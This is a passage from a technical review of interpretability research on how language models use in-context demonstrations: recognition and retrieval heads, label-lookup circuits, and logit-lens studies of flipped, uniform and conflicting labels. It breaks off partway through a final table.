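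It is unclear why digits should need different recognition heads. In the three Llama models, the heads found with "positive" and "negative" on SST-2 were also necessary on RTE, where the labels are "true" and "false", so the same heads can serve very different words. The models may have a fairly general mechanism for answer words and another for digits, but these tests don't establish that.

Yang and colleagues used steering to test whether the heads' outputs are enough to restore performance without demonstrations. For each group of heads, they averaged each head's output over 50 few-shot prompts, summed the averages, and added the resulting vector to the hidden state at the answer position, halfway through the model. The vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, while the vector from the learning heads usually helped less. In the two Qwen models, which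 already scored above 20% without demonstrations, the two vectors worked about equally well.

Averaging puts learning heads at a disadvantage in this test. In the small case, a learning head might write (0, 1, 0) when $A$ is correct and (0, −1, 0) when $B$ is correct. Over equal numbers of both, its average output is zero, however important it is on each prompt. A recognition head that always writes (2, 0, 0) still has an average output of (2, 0, 0). The learning vector's effect is therefore weak partly because the vector is built by averaging.

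Learning vectors did better than recognition vectors when the models had to write a positive or negative film review. If the prompts were balanced between the two sentiments, the averaging problem applies here too, and much of the improvement may have come from getting the model to write a coherent review at all. One output sampled without steering or demonstrations was a list of questions about the purpose of the review.

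In a further steering test, which used outputs from individual prompts, recognition heads moved the hidden state towards the label span, and learning heads increased the difference between the correct label and the others. Yang and colleagues had selected the heads by scoring them for exactly those effects, so this result was nearly guaranteed. The removal experiments are stronger evidence because they measured valid answers and accuracy, which were not used to select the heads.

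### What a label token stores when labels are arbitrary

With labels such as "foo" and "bar", the model can't rely on associations from training and has to look up which label went with which class. In their preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao trace this lookup in the base versions of Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B (36 layers each) and of Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers). They number layers from zero.

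The prompts had up to twelve demonstrations and, in most tests, two classes. The classes included topics, sentiments, languages and, in some prompts, patterns such as shared endings of invented words. All the tests measured the margin between the two labels, so a head that raised both equally would not show up in the results.

In one experiment on Qwen, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which lowered the margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. Patching the label tokens' key and value vectors at every layer reproduces this change exactly, but it would do so in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only in those tokens. They therefore patched smaller sets of these vectors. The value vectors in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect. In the eight heads that most sharply favoured matching labels, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats,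 while patching the keys raised it by 0.56.

Another experiment kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. For the same eight heads, the keys now contributed −0.55 and the values +0.10. A replacement sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08, which is within error.

Each label token thus stores the label's identity in its values, which determine what later heads copy, and the class of the preceding sentence in its keys, which determine how much attention the token gets from those heads.

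About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen write the class into the label token by attending back to the words of the sentence. These layers are mostly in the middle third of the model, so "shallow" describes them poorly. No single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together accounted for 64 to 92%. Yet removing six heads identified as writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

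The lookup also depends on what the model can represent. It never worked for classes based on the third letter of a word or on rules about digits, which the model did not represent linearly at the answer position. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the hidden states, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Much of the retrieval mechanism was evidently available but lacked usable keys.

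### A repeated label opens retrieval

Most text contains no demonstrations, so copying a label after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Qwen gave one of the labels on only 10% of prompts with four demonstrations that each had a different label. It retrieved labels much more readily when they repeated.

Gao and Gao traced this difference to sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9, which attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then collect the repeat signal at the answer position. Along a single direction there, prompts with repeated labels scored about +18 and matched prompts without repeats scored about −21. Removing sixteen random heads changed the +18 score by less than one unit, but removing the sixteen identified heads lowered it to −0.3. That still left about half of the separation, and Gao and Gao could not identify its source.

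The signal works by changing where retrieval heads put their attention. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. In these models, most of that attention goes to the first position in the prompt. Adding the repeat signal to prompts without repeats lowered the first position's attention score, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Random directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

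To describe the retrieval, Gao and Gao divide the positions into label tokens whose class matches the query, other label tokens, the first position and everything else. In slightly simplified notation, the matching labels receive this share of the attention:

$$m = \frac{n w}{n w + (N - n) + r + s}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $n$ is the number whose class matches. Each position's weight is the exponential of its attention score, before the softmax divides by the total. A non-matching label has a score of zero, so its weight is 1. A matching label has weight $w$, the first position has weight $s$, and the remaining positions have a combined weight of $r$.

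Suppose six of twelve demonstrations match, $w = 4$, $r = 2$ and $s = 28$. The matching labels get $24/(24 + 6 + 2 + 28) = 0.40$ of the attention, and the others get 0.10. If the repeat signal is absent and the first position's attention score is 2 nats higher, $s$ rises to about 207 and these shares fall to about 0.10 and 0.025.

In both cases, matching labels get four times as much attention as the others. Suppose the head copies the earlier label vectors $A$ and $B$ in proportion to its attention, and $A$ is the matching label. With the signal, the head writes $0.4A + 0.1B = (0.5, 0.3, 0)$, which raises $A$ by 0.8 and $B$ by 0.2. Without the signal, $A$ rises by about 0.2 and $B$ by about 0.05. The signal therefore raises both labels and widens the gap between them in the same head and layer.

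By Yang and colleagues' measures, such a head is partly a recognition head and partly a learning head. Its learning score is about 1.03 out of 2, with or without the repeat signal. The signal raises only its recognition score, from about 0.15 to 0.58, even though it also makes the margin four times as large. In the real models, the signal also slightly increased the preference for matching labels, by 0.34 to 0.48 nats in the three readers.

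### Where the formula fails

The formula has three constants per head ($w$, $r$ and $s$), but the data can only determine the sum of $r$ and $s$. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. The fitted formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 Qwen heads and 124 of 125 Llama heads. This is a lenient test for many of the heads, because the formula is unlikely to be off by 0.1 when a head puts only 0.05 of its attention on matching labels.

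When prompts had only one demonstration per class, the same constants predicted attention with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The prediction failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a target of a median error below 0.07, but the error was 0.15 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama, and the formula overestimated attention for more than nine heads in ten. In the numerical example, the formula predicts that nine matching labels out of eighteen will get 0.48 of the attention, up from 0.40. The real heads showed almost no increase. One Qwen head put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine.

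Each head seems to have a nearly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, so adding demonstrations splits that attention more ways. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this limit. Because of it, the formula describes prompts of a given length but can't be used to predict how retrieval improves with more demonstrations.

### From the query's class to the label scores

Two Qwen heads, in layers 22 and 23, write much of the information about the query's class to the answer position. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with one from the other class, the margin fell by 1.33 nats. Patching only these two heads' outputs reproduced 40% of that fall, while patching random pairs from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats. The pair's output points in a largely different direction from the class information at the label tokens, but the later heads can still match one to the other.

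These heads are a real counterpart to the last row of the small case. They write information that other heads rely on to pick a label, so their direct effect on the labels is a poor measure of their importance.

About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, perform the lookup. They compare the query's class with the keys of the label tokens and copy the labels that match. On new prompts, removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing any single reader lowered it by no more than 0.09 nats. In a related analysis, the intact margin on twelve-demonstration prompts was about 0.68 nats, so losing the twenty readers could remove most or all of the preference for the correct label.

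A patching test measured how much information passes through these heads. With rare-word labels, changing the class of one demonstration's sentence lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching in only the twenty readers' outputs from the changed prompt lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% of the full effect. With symbol labels such as "foo", the share was 57%.

Reader heads attend more to recent label tokens, which would make the answer depend on the order of the demonstrations. A separate group of 24 heads in layers 22 to 34 counteracts this by lowering the score of the latest label. Removing these opposing heads raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but also biased the model towards whichever label appeared last. The opposing heads therefore lower the average margin but make it less dependent on order.

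In the last six layers, other heads copy the information gathered by the reader heads into the label scores. Gao and Gao split the 0.68-nat margin by component. Attention contributed +0.66 in layers 30 to 35 and +0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late feed-forward blocks contributed −0.11.

These figures attribute each effect to the component that wrote to the scores last, so they understate the other routes. In the patching test, Gao and Gao traced the readers' effect forward and found that about a quarter of it passed through the late attention heads, about two-fifths passed through the late feed-forward blocks, and the rest reached the scores directly.

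The work is spread over many heads partly because each contributes so little. No Qwen head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a 1.3-nat margin needs at least seven. But this can't be the only reason. After removing seventeen reader heads, Gao and Gao amplified the other three fourfold, which reduced the loss with rare-word labels from 0.89 to 0.46 nats. Stronger amplification made the loss worse, so the removed heads must have supplied information that the other three did not.

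They also tested whether the identified heads were sufficient. They kept 79 heads and the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced the other heads' outputs at the answer position with outputs from another prompt. With symbol labels, the margin started at 0.55 nats and fell by 0.28. With rare words as labels, it started at 1.14 and fell by 0.47. When they instead kept random sets of heads of about the same size, the margin fell by 0.65 and 0.98. The model processed the label tokens normally throughout, so this tests how it retrieves stored information, not how it stores it.

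### Differences between the three models

The same broad mechanism appeared in all three models, but the routes differed. The table shows how much the margin changes, in nats, when the sentence in one demonstration changes class, with rare words as the labels.

| Intervention | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole prompt | −1.80 | −2.05 | −1.92 |
| Patch only twenty readers | −1.08 | −2.16 | −0.86 |
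| Patch the readers, with inputs to the late attention and feed-forward blocks fixed | −0.39 | −0.79 | −1.09 |

In SmolLM3, the twenty readers accounted for the entire effect. In Llama, they accounted for about 45%, and fixing the inputs to the last six layers did not reduce that figure. Llama therefore doesn't need the late copying stage that Qwen and SmolLM3 use. Its readers also span the second half of the model, layers 14 to 27 of 28, whereas Qwen's are mainly in layers 21 to 29 of 36.

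The effect of the query's class was also less concentrated outside Qwen. Gao and Gao found no pair of heads in SmolLM3 that carried 40% of this effect, and in Llama the computation was spread over layers 10 to 27. Llama's opposing heads were individually weak, but removing 24 of them together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

Llama restricts retrieval less than Qwen when no label repeats, giving a label on 67% of such prompts compared with Qwen's 10%. Adding the repeat signal raised the margin in all three models, but removing the heads that detect repeats was less informative. In SmolLM3, removing them also raised the margin, by 0.90 nats, apparently because those heads carry other information too. Gao and Gao therefore claim that the repeat detectors control retrieval only for Qwen.

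### How the parts arise in training

Gao and Gao used intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family, to see which abilities appeared first. They tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model, with thirty prompts of each kind.

Both models already copied repeated labels at their first checkpoints, after 21 billion and 42 billion training tokens respectively. Between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned to withhold labels when none repeated. The larger model already did this at its first checkpoint. Retrieval by class appeared only in the larger model, which did it with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens.

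Gao and Gao describe the model as learning copying first, then withholding, then retrieval by class, but neither model shows the whole sequence. The smaller one learns copying before withholding but never learns retrieval by class, and the larger one can already copy and withhold at the first measurement. Training order also needn't match layer order, because a part that develops late can be in any layer.

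To test why the repeat signal develops, researchers trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Its prompts contained invented three-word sentences, and the words in each sentence shared exactly one hidden class. Every prompt used newly drawn labels. The model learned the task abruptly, between 8,000 and 30,000 training steps. It stored classes at the label tokens and retrieved them with one or two attention heads in the last layer.

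At first, no repeat signal appeared. Retrieval always gave the right answer in training, even when no label repeated, so nothing in training favored suppressing it. Gao and Gao then changed the training data so that, on prompts without repeats, the correct answer was an unpredictable new label. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four developed a signal that distinguished prompts with repeated labels from those without. The margin was about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they did not.

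Changing the signal affected retrieval, though not equally in every run. Pushing it towards "no repeats" lowered the margin on prompts with repeats from 9.1 to 0.7 nats in one run and from 9.0 to 1.1 in another. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to 7.0 and 5.8. In this small model, the signal developed because retrieval sometimes led to wrong answers. The signal in Qwen could have developed for a similar reason during training on ordinary text, but the experiment can't confirm that.

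Other toy models show how recognising a set of labels can develop separately from using the pairs. In *Beyond the Induction Circuit*, Zhao and Inoue (2025) gave each artificial input 16 attributes and had the model predict the value of one of them in each prompt. The attributes fell into four groups, each with its own 16 possible labels. When the inputs contained no information but the demonstrations' labels were visible, the model had no way to choose among the 16 labels in the correct group, but it still favoured that group over the other 48.

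The model with two layers and eight heads later improved abruptly. In the example shown, attention from the query moved from the demonstrations' inputs to their labels after the jump. Those labels did not include the right answer, so simple copying could not explain the improvement. However, the ability was narrow, since a one-layer version performed near chance on attributes with values it had not seen in training.

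Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, observed a clearer sequence in a model with two attention layers and a small classifier. They defined three tasks, each with its own random assignment of labels to 64 types of item. A prompt showed four items with their labels, then a new item. The model had to infer the task from the labelled items and then recall that task's label for the new one.

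| Phase of training | Accuracy | First attention layer | Second attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Attends to the query | Attends to the query |
| 2 | About 75% | Attends to the labels | Attends to the query |
| 3 | 100% | Combines each item with its label | Attends to the combined pairs |

In the first phase, the model did not use the demonstrations, so it could not determine which of the three tasks applied. In the second, it used the labels in the demonstrations but not the information about which label went with which input.

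To explain how labels alone can help, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks, in which each label belonged to only one item per task and no item appeared twice. Suppose the query's label is "foo" under one task and "bar" under the other. If "foo" already appears on another item in the prompt, the answer must be "bar". With $K$ item types and four demonstrations, the chance that the model can rule out the wrong label this way is

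$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{K-2}{4}}{\binom{K-1}{4}} = \frac{4}{K-1}.$$

With nine item types, the model can rule out the wrong label on half of the prompts. It guesses between two labels on the other half, so its accuracy is 75%.

Minegishi and colleagues connect this phase with the finding that language models often perform well when demonstrations have random labels, but the resemblance is limited. In a film-review prompt, the demonstrations' labels are the possible answers, so using them should raise those labels. Using the labels in the simplified toy task's prompt should instead lower them, because a label that appears there can't be the answer.

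By the third phase, the first layer had stopped attending from the query to the labels and instead combined each item with its label, much as Gao and Gao's writers do. In the one-head model, the label-only circuit was therefore a temporary stage of training and did not remain as an early layer of the final computation. Models with several heads per layer improved more smoothly, and different heads could specialise in different circuits at the same time. In a larger model, some heads could therefore keep identifying the label set while others learn to use the item-label pairs.

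## Wrong, flipped and uniform labels traced through the layers

In an ordinary film-review prompt, the demonstrations and the meaning of the word "positive" both favour that label after a warm review, so we can't tell from its rank which of them raised it. If the demonstrations label praise "negative" instead, the two influences favour different labels. A researcher can then track the labels' ranking through the layers to look for the depth at which each influence takes effect.

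### The depth at which wrong demonstrations matter

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Overthinking the Truth*. They tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters on fourteen classification datasets, using up to 40 demonstrations. In some prompts, all the labels were correct. In others, they consistently replaced each class's label with that of another class. Krishna Kumar later replaced labels in the same way, with at most eight demonstrations.

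With 40 wrong demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with 40 correct ones. On the datasets with more than two labels, the model gave the label that the wrong rule assigns about twice as often as without demonstrations, so it was partly following the rule and not just making random errors. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points and half-correct labels by 12.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy after every layer. On tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label's probability was above its median across the dataset. This removes the effect of a general preference for one label, but it doesn't show how high either label ranked in the vocabulary.

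Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations in the early layers, then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The split came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and at layers 13 to 17 in Llama 2-7B, both of which have 32 layers. These layers are in the first or middle third of the models, although Halawi and colleagues describe the influence of wrong demonstrations as late.

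After the split, accuracy with wrong demonstrations fell. On all but one dataset, GPT-J's labels were more accurate when read from layer 16 than from the final layer. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. To find the components responsible, they zeroed the outputs of all late layers, then of only the late attention heads, then of only the late feed-forward blocks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

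| Model (layers; cut after) | Demonstrations | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (48; 30) | Wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL (48; 30) | Correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-J (28; 16) | Wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J (28; 16) | Correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (44; 32) | Wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
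| GPT-NeoX (44; 32) | Correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

In GPT-J, late attention clearly accounts for the fall after layer 16. The evidence is weaker in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX none of the three cuts changed accuracy with wrong demonstrations by more than the standard error. Even in GPT-J, stopping at layer 16 leaves more than half of the final gap, since correct demonstrations were already 16 points ahead of wrong ones at that layer.

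The accuracy that remains in the middle layers seems to come from the meaning of the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on SST-2 and kept the wrong pairing, accuracy in the middle layers no longer exceeded chance, though it still fell in later layers. Only the demonstrations determine whether "A" or "B" is right, so the fall means that the model learned the pairing in the demonstrations.

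The logit lens works poorly on early layers, but its errors are unlikely to explain the split because the same lens was used for both kinds of prompt. Belrose and colleagues also found overthinking with the tuned lens, including in BLOOM-560M, from a model family on which the logit lens works poorly.

### Heads that copy the wrong label

Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend from the answer position to labels whose inputs belong to the query's class. If $a_i$ is the head's attention to the $i$-th demonstration's label, $c_i$ that demonstration's true class, $c$ the query's class and $C$ the number of classes, the head's score is

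$$\mathrm{PM} = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i.$$

With two classes, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the matching labels and 0.1 on the others scores 0.5. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the layers where the accuracy curves split.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J were chosen using a toy task that sorts objects into plants, sports and animals. On that task, the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the average difference for random sets of five heads was close to zero. Setting the five heads' outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average over the fourteen datasets.

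The benefit varied between datasets. With half-correct labels, removing the heads closed 47% of the gap on AG News but slightly widened it on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset.

Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads", but the definition is not specific to false labels. The heads look up the label paired with the query's class in the demonstrations, much like the heads Gao and Gao found that retrieve arbitrary labels. With correct demonstrations they would copy the right label, and removing them did little harm, probably because the meaning of the words already favoured that label.

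### Eight identical labels

Unlike flipped labels, identical labels follow no rule that links inputs to answers. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested identical labels using short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and the labels "dog" and "cat". All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the query described a dog. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

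With uniform labels, accuracy was at most 12% in all six models, which came from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. With a balanced mixture of labels, it was 51 to 86%. In three models that Liu also tested on sentiment, temperature and size, accuracy with uniform labels stayed below 15% on every task.

These figures cover only queries whose answer was the missing label, so they don't show that the models stopped distinguishing dogs from cats. Suppose a description favours the right animal by 2.5 nats and eight "cat" labels favour "cat" by 4 nats whatever the query is. The margin for the right answer would be −1.5 nats on descriptions of dogs and 6.5 nats on descriptions of cats. Accuracy would be 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, even though the scores would still depend on the animal as strongly as before.

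Calibration can test this explanation, because it estimates the general preference for "cat" from an empty query and removes it. In Pythia-1B, calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 60%. Liu treats the other 40 points as an effect that bias can't explain. But the same model scored between 56% and about 80% in different runs with balanced demonstrations, so at most about 20 points remain unexplained. Calibration fully restored accuracy on an arithmetic task but had no effect on a negation task.

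The position of the labels also mattered. Replacing the last "cat" demonstration with a correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same change to the first demonstration had no effect. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", and 0% with eight "cat" labels.

### Do the listed labels set the limits of the answer?

Liu argues that models treat the demonstrations' labels as a complete list of possible answers. The main evidence comes from demonstrations labelled with five nonsense words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", in a shuffled order. Four models gave these words a combined 42 to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. When all the labels were "foo", that word received more than 92%.

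The low probability of "dog" is weak evidence that the nonsense labels pushed it down. In a related test with four animals, Liu found that the probability of the right answer was no higher than 0.002 even without demonstrations. The table shows how the demonstrations' labels changed the probability of "dog" after a description of a dog.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
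|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| "Dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", balanced | 0.327 | 0.563 | 0.820 |
| "Cat", "bird" and "fish" only | 0.035 | 0.345 | 0.409 |
| "Cat" only | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

When "dog" was missing from the labels, its probability was lower than in the balanced prompts, which Liu cites as support for the closed list. But it was still about 170 times as high in Llama and 400 times as high in Qwen as it was without demonstrations. The demonstrations evidently made animal names in general more likely, including one that didn't appear in them. Yang and colleagues found something similar with professions. Llama2-70B often named the right profession even when no demonstration contained it.

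Even eight "cat" labels made the correct label, "dog", more probable than it was without demonstrations, but they raised "cat" more and put it far ahead. A plot of only the correct label's rank could show an improvement, even though the model was now giving the wrong answer every time.

Liu also used the two-token labels "very positive" and "very negative". The probability of the shared word "very" rose from below 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98, whichever sentiment the demonstrations showed. After "very", the probability of "positive" was 0.80 to 0.86 if all the demonstrations were positive and 0.05 to 0.17 if they were all negative. With labels like these, the model adopts the format at one token position and chooses the label at another, so a researcher could study each separately.

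### Restoring the missing label

To find where uniform labels take effect, Liu paired each all-"cat" prompt with one that had the same query and balanced labels. The experiment copied attention outputs at the answer position from the balanced run into the all-"cat" run. Recovery is the share of the difference in the probability of "dog" that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{uniform}}}.$$

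In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced prompts. The average recovery was 98.4%. Layer 7 alone recovered 47.8%, and each of the thirteen other layers recovered less than 11%. This set ranked second among all 560 sets of three layers, and the average set recovered 18%.

Four heads in layers 7, 8 and 10 were enough to recover 87.6%. However, when Liu zeroed the heads with the largest direct effect in favour of "cat", "dog" remained near zero, so other heads could produce the same error.

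Llama-3.2-1B also has 16 layers, but the effect was more spread out. The best single layer, layer 14, recovered 6.7%, and the best five recovered 89.2%.

These patches come from prompts in which "dog" is one of the labels. They may transfer a general increase for "dog", a better match between the query and its label, or both. Taking the patch from a balanced prompt with a query about a cat would help separate these effects. If "dog" rose almost as much with this patch, the patch would mainly be restoring the missing label to the label set.

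Liu also applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, "dog" outscored "cat" on nearly all the queries, whether the labels were uniform or balanced. By layer 14, accuracy with uniform labels was 0%. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

Two problems weaken this conclusion. Accuracy with balanced labels also fell after layer 11, to 49%, so uniform labels explain only part of the drop. And since all the scored queries described dogs, a constant preference for "dog" in the middle layers would also produce perfect accuracy. Repeating the layer-by-layer test with all-"dog" demonstrations and queries about cats would show whether the model had identified the animal.

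### The argument against the Bayesian account

On the Bayesian account, the model averages over possible tasks. Liu agrees that eight "cat" labels would then be strong evidence for a task whose answer is always "cat", but objects that the varied nonsense labels belong to no coherent concept, so they should leave the model undecided between tasks and let "dog" return.

That follows only if every task in the model's prior has meaningful answers. Training text also contains lists, codes and invented names, so the prior could include a task of reusing words already seen in the answer slot. Suppose this task draws the next label from the earlier labels with probability 0.5, each equally likely, and otherwise from any of 50,000 words. Suppose also that the ordinary task of naming animals gives each nonsense word a probability of one in a million.

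Liu's prompts had eight labels drawn from five words, so five labels were new and three were repeats. Under the reuse task, the first label has probability $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the other four new ones about $10^{-5}$ each, and the repeats at least 0.1 each. The whole sequence then has a probability of at least $2 \times 10^{-28}$, compared with $10^{-48}$ under the animal task. Even if the reuse task started out a million times less probable than the animal task, it would end up about $10^{14}$ times more probable.

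The model should then give each nonsense word a probability of about 0.1, or 0.5 for the five together, and almost nothing to "dog". Liu observed 0.08 to 0.13 for each word and 0.42 to 0.67 in total. This result is compatible with the Bayesian account but isn't evidence for it, because the 0.5 in this example could have been any number. If defenders can add a new task after every surprising result, the account explains very little. A real test would have to fix the prior first and then predict, for instance, how the total changes with the number of different nonsense words.

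Liu also objects that no Bayesian calculation would reach the right answer and then discard it. But the Bayesian account describes only the final probabilities, not how the layers compute them. A model could first compute the likely answer under the animal task, then give more weight to another task that fits the demonstrations better. The logit lens might then show "dog" ahead at layer 10 and "cat" ahead at layer 14, even though the final output was the correct weighted average.

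The effect of order is harder to explain with a Bayesian model. If the demonstrations are independent examples of one fixed task, moving the single "dog" label from first place to last shouldn't change the answer, yet accuracy went from 0% to 100%. A Bayesian model would have to let the task change partway through the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the attention heads Gao and Gao studied attend more to recent labels.

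### One wrong demonstration among correct ones

The word "dog" has a meaning from training that competes with the demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) avoids this competition by using tasks that the models can't do without demonstrations. One task is to work out which arithmetic operation a placeholder stands for, and the other is to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

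The researchers changed one demonstration to follow a different rule and left the rest correct. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The single bad demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58 points on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct.

When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the bad demonstration's rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are weaker evidence if there were few possible operations. With only two wrong operations to choose from, a random error would match the bad demonstration half the time.

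To find where the models represent the rules, Jiao and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect each operation in the hidden states. With correct demonstrations, the classifiers assigned high confidence only to the right operation. When one demonstration was wrong, they also detected the operation it followed, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

The logit lens gave readable results only in much later layers. For this test, the researchers changed the prompt to ask for the operation itself, so that its name would be the next token. Both operations had a probability near zero until the last layers. The table shows some of the readings, starting with the first layer where either probability was noticeable.

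| Reading | Correct demonstrations: right operation | Other operation | One bad demonstration: right operation | Bad demonstration's operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First noticeable rise | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 1 layer later | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 2 layers later | 0.232 | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 4 layers later | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.371 | 0.193 |
| Last reading | 0.532 | 0.000 | 0.393 | 0.221 |

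With one bad demonstration, the two operations on average start level, rise together and then separate. This resembles the sequence in the two-stage claim, but the average would also show both rising if the right operation rose alone on some prompts and the wrong one alone on others. With correct demonstrations, the other operation stays at zero throughout. So only the operations that the demonstrations illustrate rise in the ranking, rather than every valid operation rising before the model chooses one.

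Jiao and colleagues propose that conflicts arise in early and middle layers and that the model resolves them, sometimes wrongly, in late layers. To test this, they identified two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads" attend strongly to one demonstration and change their output a lot when that demonstration is wrong. "Susceptible heads" reduce their direct support for the right operation over the wrong one when a wrong demonstration appears. Vulnerability heads were mostly in early and middle layers, and susceptible heads were mostly in late layers.

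The second measure tends to favour late heads because it counts only a head's direct contribution to the final scores. An earlier head that causes errors through a later one would not stand out. So the locations of the two groups are weaker evidence for two phases than they first appear.

Masking the heads is a better test. For each group, the table shows the largest relative improvement in accuracy on the arithmetic task with a bad demonstration, among trials with 5, 8 or 10 masked heads.

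| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

A relative improvement of 11.1% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 55.6%. Masking random heads lowered accuracy by up to 4.9%, so the vulnerability heads do contribute to the errors, but most of the damage probably has other sources. The gains also didn't rise steadily with the number of heads masked. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking five vulnerability heads had no effect, masking eight improved accuracy by 11.1%, and masking ten improved it by 8.2%.

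Masking the vulnerability heads also reduced the susceptible heads' support for the wrong operation more than masking random heads did. This suggests that errors from the earlier vulnerability heads affect the later susceptible heads.

### Splitting the margin into two parts

Gao and Gao measured how much of a label's lead comes from the demonstrations and how much from the word's meaning, which none of these experiments does. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B two versions of each prompt, both with twelve demonstrations and meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". The labels had their usual meaning in one version and were swapped in the other, so that sentences about animals had the label "food".

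Let $M$ be the margin in favour of the label that fits the demonstrations. In the natural version, the meaning of the words supports that label, and in the exchanged version it supports the other one. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the words' meaning, then

$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P,$$

and therefore

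$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{exchanged}}), \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_{\text{natural}} - M_{\text{exchanged}}).$$

With $R = 2.8$ and $P = 2.5$ nats, the margin is 5.3 in the natural version and 0.3 in the exchanged one. The label that fits the demonstrations is about 200 times as probable as the other label in the natural version, but only 1.35 times as probable in the exchanged version. The demonstrations contribute 2.8 nats in both versions, but the words' meaning cancels most of that in the exchanged one, so the small margin doesn't imply that the model barely used the demonstrations.

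These values are close to the real ones for Qwen3-4B, whose margins were 5.40 and 0.35. The same measurements at four sizes of Qwen3 show how the balance changes. All values are in nats.

| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P | Symbols such as "foo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
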